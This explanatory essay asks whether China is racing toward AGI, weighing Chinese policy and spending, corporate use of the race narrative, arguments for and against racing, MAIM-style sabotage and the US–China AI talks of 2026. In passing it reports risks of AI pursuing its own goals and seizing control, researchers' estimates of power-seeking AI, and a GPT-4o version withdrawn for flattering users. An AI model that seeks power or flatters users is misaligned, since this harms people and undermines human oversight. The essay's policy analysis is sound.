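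China's most comprehensive AI plan is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). A commentary in the South China Morning Post lists the plan's three deadlines.

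| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI embedded in the six fields, and 70% penetration of smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90% penetration |
| 2035 | A full transition to an economy and society that run on AI |

These targets measure AI use, so China could meet them with open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. An AGI used only inside one laboratory would contribute nothing to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The South China Morning Post commentary also says the plan stops short of pursuing AGI, but takes its emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of wider ambitions.

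China's economic targets also favour applying AI over selling it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Local governments have copied the adoption targets. The Chongqing municipal government's AI plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), repeats the 90% goal and adds a target of 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) for the size of the core AI industry.

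AGI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, seven months after AI Plus. The plan has China "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any particular approach. The plan also mentions embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. According to American Affairs, Chinese advocates of embodied AI tend to think that it, rather than ever larger language models, will lead to AGI. But the journal says that perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

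### The Chinese term for AGI

Part of the disagreement about China's aims is over translation. Transformer notes that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, more directly means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, finds that Beijing's city government used "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably in a 2023 policy. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who do think that China is pursuing AGI, put the Chinese term first among the common misconceptions in CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

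The 2023 policy gives some support to each side. Most of it concerns computing power, training data and applications, which any AI policy might cover. But it also calls for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. This passage probably refers to something closer to human-level AI, since a city wouldn't need new paths to a technology that its offices can already buy.

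China's national leaders have discussed AGI too. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the China-focused consultancy Sinolytics, dates explicit discussion of AGI at Politburo level to April 2023, but says that China had not officially made it a national goal by July 2025.

The two governments also chose different words in September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to its term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. The American name is weak evidence of American aims, because the Trump administration also uses "superintelligence" for ordinary AI. Beijing's choice is slightly more informative,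 since it suggests that China did not want to present itself as competing for superintelligence, but a government with a secret programme would have chosen the same words.

### The evidence of AGI ambition

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's aim. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, presented a roadmap in which AGI was "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, said in 2026 that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*.

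Yao described this as a personal goal, and Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* says that such remarks often reflect the speaker's own views, because Chinese companies frequently have no agreed definition of AGI. Alibaba also wants its Qwen models to become the "Android for the AI era", so predictions of superintelligence help its business, as they help OpenAI's. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba have produced some of China's best models, and their leaders' ambitions matter whether or not the government shares them.

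The clearest case of state support is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city government and national ministries backed from its creation in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has compared its work to "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. Some American officials favour a similar comparison, to the Manhattan Project. But CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory whose sole mission is AGI, and the institute has chosen not to build huge language models.

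Zhu believes real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China supports embodied AI research both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If Zhu is right, Americans who look only for giant data centres could miss part of a Chinese effort to build AGI. But robots are also useful in factories, so China's spending on them is weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI.

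The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes the fullest case that the national government is pursuing AGI. It traces the aim to the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on "general" AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a lever for winning global technological competition, and in April 2025 he urged its members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Shanghai announced an AGI programme the same month, with separate work on embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

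Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui province were for "innovation application", which sounds more like ordinary industrial policy than a search for superhuman intelligence. More than 120 companies entered the Inner Mongolia competition in 2023, while Anhui's attracted over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. The Jamestown Foundation also treats the AI Plus plan's support for AI agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) as support for AGI. By that standard, almost every government with an AI strategy is pursuing AGI. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech.

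Its better argument is that Beijing can pursue both frontier research and adoption. Wide use of AI brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs reduce dependence on foreign technology. An adoption plan therefore does not prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. This is a sound objection to treating AI Plus as the whole of Chinese policy, and it fits CNAS's finding that AGI is rising in priority.

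Specialists still disagree about whether China's government is pursuing AGI. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* says that the United States and China are racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building it. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI and see AI as a tool for other ends. Chan's view better fits the published national targets, which set dates for AI adoption but none for AGI. Even if CSET is right, Beijing may not believe that whichever country reaches AGI first will dominate the other.

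### Money and chips

China's spending does not suggest that it is racing toward AGI. The state has set up an $8.2 billion AI fund for start-ups, about 1% of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies have invested tens of billions of dollars more. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including money from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

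Amadori and colleagues cite a larger Chinese figure, a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. Even if all of it went to AI, it would be about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on computing infrastructure for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

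However, low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them whatever its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, with fewer chips and less capital, to bet everything on scaling up models. If that explains their restraint, the restraint could end once China makes enough chips of its own.

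How Beijing uses its existing chips is more revealing. Transformer finds no concerted effort to centralise them, which a state-led AGI project would need. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool resources across public and private data centres. But pooling may only let more companies rent computing power, whereas a sprint to AGI would reserve the best chips for one or two projects. RAND also complains that the state allocates chips to companies inefficiently, which suggests that they are not all going to the strongest laboratories.

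Beijing has also made Chinese companies seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200. A government that expected the contest to end in two or three years would probably take every good foreign chip it could get. RAND describes a choice between faster progress on models now and greater resilience to sanctions later, and Beijing seems to have chosen resilience in the case of the H200. Distrust of American hardware may be another reason, but the decision is hard to reconcile with a rush toward AGI.

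### The charge against American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one (quoted in Amadori et al.). He concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of it (quoted in Rendall et al.). He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies and that they use China to justify it.

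The Transformer article summarises a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, and gives examples of companies that used the argument and benefited.

| Company | Argument about China | Policy it wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | China spends three times as much on AI | More military spending on AI | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Palantir | Either America owns AI or its adversaries do | More military spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
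| Andreessen Horowitz | California's safety bill would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill, SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over the Communist Party's | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | The AI Action Plan backed the first two |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls | Washington cleared the H200 |

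OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Google similarly wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The paper argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

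Companies had been making this argument for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries, and several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have since launched a political fund to spend on elections, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

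The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as "a sales pitch". This is the most damaging case because Altman made a factual claim about a secret project, which no public evidence has confirmed, while most of the other examples are opinions about what might happen.

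### Testing the charge

The examples show that companies used the China argument and often got what they wanted, but they are weaker evidence that the argument caused each result. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the technology also improved greatly in those years. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway, and California's governor cited the bill's focus on the largest models as a main reason for his veto.

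OpenAI has a stake in this debate, but its warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" fairly describes China's 2017 plan, which aims for world leadership in AI by that year. The warning is misleading only if readers take it to mean that China has set a date for AGI.

American companies also disagree about export controls. Nvidia has called them "misguided", while Anthropic has urged the government to tighten them. Profit could explain both positions, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. But because companies lobby on both sides, the industry cannot have dictated export policy as a bloc. Profit does not easily explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, which would reduce Anthropic's sales.

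Amodei's essay nevertheless shows how the argument can work against regulation even when the person making it wants some. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and that they should make this lead as large as possible. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people with similar views how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without one, any rule that slows American companies can look too dangerous, however large the measured lead is.

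Many officials appear to have believed in the race. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior advisers were even blunter about China in private than in public, and that they judged every move by whether it kept China from winning. If they had only been repeating a useful slogan, they would have had less reason to do so in private. The officials could still have been wrong, or have relied too much on a small circle of advisers. Transformer names RAND and CSET among the organisations that appear to have shaped their thinking, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, financed both.

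President Trump's administration continued to describe AI as a race with China but partly abandoned the idea that AGI was the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Biden's team had used the race to justify withholding chips from China, while Trump's used it to justify selling some. Talk of a race evidently doesn't imply any particular policy, so lobbyists with very different aims can use it.

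Chinese state media also use the language of competition. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how people in the two countries talked about DeepSeek's R1. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", while China's Xinhua news agency celebrated it for putting China in the lead, with America following. Washington cited R1 as evidence that chips were getting past its controls, and Xinhua cited it as evidence that the controls had failed.

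Both governments want to lead in AI and say so, which makes "fiction" too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole. The word better fits the narrower story that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence to secure permanent dominance, for which there is still little public evidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that this story could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing against it.

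### What a sprint would look like

China could be hiding an AGI programme, and the CSET study of Wuhan warns that the United States has no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress in AI. A small research group would be easy to conceal, but a project on the scale of the leading American laboratories would be much harder to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers. Since China is short of chips, such a project would also have to take them from companies that are visibly using them.

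Beijing could also change its mind. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it has a clear path to being competitive, at least while American laboratories remain insecure. The new wording in the Five-Year Plan shows that official interest can grow. CNAS advises Washington to track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of the best models. This is sensible because an increase in chips or staff would be visible before a finished system.

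| Possible sign of a sprint | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state moves chips from several companies into one project | No concerted effort to centralise them |
| A national plan sets a date or a capability target for AGI | Dates for adoption only |
| Beijing urges companies to buy every available foreign chip | Companies need approval to buy the H200 |
| Leading laboratories stop releasing their best models openly | Most leading Chinese models are open-weight |
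| Leading researchers disappear from public work | China has told AI leaders to avoid travel to America |

Some of these signs could have innocent causes. A company might close its models to earn more from them, and the travel warning, which Amadori and colleagues cite from Reuters, may be only a precaution against espionage. An ordinary chip shortage can delay a release, as reportedly happened at Z.ai, so a delay does not necessarily mean that the state has taken a laboratory's chips.

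Moving chips into one project would be the most convincing sign of a sprint toward AGI, because Beijing would have to give up something else it wants. The agents that AI Plus promotes run on many of the same scarce chips that a crash programme would need. If China began a sprint before its chip supply improved, it would probably have to slow the spread of AI through the economy, and the 2027 target would be the first at risk.

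## What follows from acting on the claim

Washington has to choose a policy before anyone knows whether the strong claim is true. The first five steps determine how likely it is that a lead in AI would bring dominance, while China's intentions mainly affect how soon Washington must act. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the five has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all of them hold is:

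**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%**

That is the chance for one route to dominance, such as an intelligence explosion that makes a disarming strike possible. A country might also outgrow its rivals economically or discover a single unforeseen weapon. If these two routes had chances of 8% and 5%, and all three were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 27%. The total is somewhat lower because the routes are not independent, since quick copying by China would weaken all three.

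The chance that China dominates is smaller than the 27% chance that the leader does, because the leader might not be China. Suppose that, in the cases where the leader dominates, China would be the leader one time in five if the United States did not race and one time in ten if it did. Racing would then cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 5.4% to 2.7%. People insure their houses against smaller risks, so if the loss were large enough, that 2.7-point reduction would justify a great deal of effort.

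The same reasoning applies to the dangers of racing, because anyone who wants to act on a small chance of disaster has to count every disaster that the action makes more or less likely. If a race made nuclear war or losing control of AI 2.7 percentage points more likely, and that outcome was as bad as Chinese dominance, the benefit of racing would disappear. If the outcome was twice as bad, an increase of 1.35 points would be enough. These figures are also illustrations, and they leave out any benefit Americans might see in dominating China.

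### The case for seeking a lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how democracies might use a lead in AI. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported its aims. Amodei hopes that rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete. He worries that an authoritarian state with the same advantage would use it to entrench its rule.

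Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the fullest case for decisive advantage, also argues for a lead on safety grounds. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Only a country that was well ahead could give up part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI act as its operators intend, and still stay ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but give two more reasons for it. AI that cures diseases or raises incomes is worth having sooner. Safety researchers may also learn most from the most capable systems, in which case slower AI progress would slow their work too.

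Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes a less familiar argument for speed in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are to it. In a security dilemma, one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and uncertainty about the other side's abilities makes this worse. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty and give governments less time to miscalculate. AGI might then help by simulating how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions.

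Kreps's argument supports openness more than speed. It requires rivals to see each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and known computing resources. She admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing this information when its rival does not. The argument also depends on her forecast that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If AGI arrives within two or three years, as some laboratories expect, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it would achieve little.

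### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the decision as a game between two countries that can each race or hold back. They score each outcome for one country, then revise the scores twice, first to include the dangers of a race and then to allow that a lead may not bring dominance.

| Outcome | Racing advocates' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting dominance |
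|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing advocates' view, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

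That conclusion is correct only in a narrow sense. In the last column, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further argument that each country's choice influences the other's. If an American race is certain to make China race, racing scores 1. Holding back scores 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, so it is the better choice if the chance of China also holding back is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters much, so this threshold is a rough guide. Even so, restraint is harder to justify if Beijing is already committed to a race, and there is little public evidence that it is. They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does.

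They list five kinds of catastrophe that a race would make more likely:

- AI with goals of its own takes control.
- A small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from reaching AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI because competition rewards those who do.

Solving alignment would directly prevent only the first. A race also makes alignment research harder, which weakens the argument that safety researchers need the best systems quickly. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. A test that detects dangerous behaviour is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

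Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. In 2023, companies sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of this change, but not all of it, because companies still release models with faults they could have found and fixed beforehand. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

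OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the simplest version of this argument. But the company soon released a successor, so competition may have limited how long it was willing to wait. A national government can impose the same rules on every company in its country, but no authority can bind both the United States and China to the same rules.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could start a race with China and lose it. They also warn that a race could lead to war. AI is harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted, so both governments could enter a crisis believing they were ahead. One might also not know that the other had already broken into its networks. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous.

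The third danger is that AI escapes human control, in which case neither country wins. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The worry is therefore common among people who build AI, but the survey does not measure how likely a catastrophe is, because AI can seek power and fail to get it.

Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety. The plan requires China to do nothing while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated by an American attack with bearable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United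 States.

They propose a modest alternative, joint research on safety. They prefer this to a ban on superintelligence, which they doubt would last because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also think a country should share its safety solutions even if its rival gives nothing in return. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when Washington shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison works best for methods that only make AI safer. A method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful to an army, and a government would be slower to share it.

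### Preventive attack and sabotage

The belief that AI will be decisive, even if false, can cause a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. Fearon may be right that AI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, but a Chinese leader who thought otherwise might attack American AI projects before they succeeded, and an American president might do the same to Chinese projects.

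Such a preventive attack could take many forms, including missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Mueller notes that some of these would require very little of an attacker, who might therefore try them despite a low chance of success. The victim might also be unable to prove who was responsible, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation.

A preventive attack may be unlikely, for two reasons. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy them and then use the technology better. It would then want to spy on American laboratories, and wrecking them would defeat that purpose. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But this second reason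 holds only if leaders don't believe the strong claim. Each official who tells the public that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world gives the other side a better reason to strike first. Brundage fears that leaders would have little time to check such a belief, because AI can change the outlook within weeks or months.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose making the threat of attack part of a stable system. They call it "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and model it on mutually assured destruction. Each country would warn the other that it would disable any project that came close to superintelligence. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, with the bombing of data centres only as a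 last resort. Neither country would then have much reason to race, because it would expect to lose whatever it built.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could buy time for safety research. They also find several weaknesses in it:

- It can slow AI down but not stop it. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a future developer may not need a data centre large enough to find and attack.
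- It becomes more dangerous as security improves. If AI finds and fixes the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on, missiles are the only threat left.
- It works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. Someone who does not take the threat seriously will keep building.
- A country could attack by mistake, because it wrongly thought that a particular data centre was training the most advanced AI.

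Mistakes of this kind could be common. Suppose that 5% of suspicious data centres contain a forbidden project, and that an intelligence service identifies 90% of those but wrongly accuses 10% of the others. Only about a third of its accusations would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real projects are rare. Nuclear deterrence partly avoids this problem because a missile launch is easier to recognise than a training run.

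MAIM also conflicts with the most obvious defence against preventive attack. Mueller would have governments harden and hide their AI projects and keep spare capacity elsewhere, but MAIM depends on those projects remaining visible and easy to disable. His other two approaches are to threaten retaliation and to offer rewards for restraint, such as shared technology or more openness. Rewards fit MAIM better, since a country that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack the wrong site.

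Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning that it is "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, winning the race would do a government little good, because it would probably be unable to control the superintelligence.

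### Putting adoption first

People who expect a long contest over adoption would put less effort into reaching AGI first and more into engineers, electricity, factories and the government's own use of AI. These policies are useful whether or not AI turns out to be decisive. The country that adopts AI best becomes richer and better armed even if AI is not decisive, and more electricity and a government that can use AI quickly will also help if it is. These policies also give China less reason to fear a sudden attack than a secret crash programme would, though wide use of AI in the armed forces could still alarm China.

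The adoption-first approach offers little protection in the unlikely event that the strong claim is true. A well-trained workforce would not help much against a rival whose AI could disable the country's defences within a year. However, supporters of the approach can consistently back some inexpensive precautions. Better security at the leading laboratories makes sense to anyone who sees even a small chance that a stolen model could be decisive. So does the early-warning system for self-improving AI that Narayanan and Kapoor want, which would help a government recognise when to change its policy.

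A Manhattan Project for AGI is much harder to justify as insurance. It would be expensive, Beijing would notice it, and it might cause the race it was meant to win. In the illustration at the start, the project would be justified only if it reduced the chance of Chinese dominance by more than it raised the chance of war and loss of control.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed a different use for the American lead. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

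Amodei argues that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows. If the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half its present speed while China keeps going at full speed, China catches up in 14 months. If the United States stops completely, China catches up in seven. China would probably take longer, because its companies copy a good deal from American ones and would have less to copy. But a lead of this size is enough for only one pause, and the United States couldn't stay ahead at a permanently slower pace unless China slowed down too.

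Trump rejected the proposal, replying that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Two weeks later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei thinks the American lead gives the country time for safety, while Trump thinks slowing down would waste that lead.

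Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but most measurements of released models in 2026 put it at four to nine months. Unreleased American models might explain part of the difference. If he is wrong, he may take risks that only a longer lead could justify. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have more reason to fear being left behind. Kreps worries about this kind of uncertainty, but Trump also ruled out her remedy, saying "I'm not looking to open it up."

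Others want to go further than Amodei. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, responded to Wang's essay with a post calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party had won both houses of Congress on 3 November, but one member's post is weak evidence of what the party will do.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

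Trump was more willing to talk to China than to slow down. At their September summit in Washington, he and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely but use different names for the technology. CBS News reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

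In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This comes close to the joint safety work that Rendall and colleagues recommend. Bessent also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

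Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi did speak publicly of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise covers much more, but its terms are vaguer, because even a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has taken part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, quoted by VOA, warns that wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on such recommendations.

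The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. According to *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the three declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The declaration creates no new limits on weapons, but it would be odd for a government to sign it while openly expecting AI to let it win such a war.

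Competition continued alongside the talks. Washington's latest limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones were available.

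The agreements of 2026 do more to prevent misunderstanding than to restrain a race, because neither country has agreed to limit what it builds or to let the other check. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick message could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. Messages would help less in what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can talk.

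Checking would be difficult even if both countries wanted it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI look alike and inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. But a state that expected AI to make it dominant would have a strong reason to leave its most important system unmarked.

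Public reports do not show whether the dialogue held a formal session in November, as both governments had planned. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could put the Shenzhen promise in writing there, or agree on which incidents each country must report, without either country giving up any of its lead.
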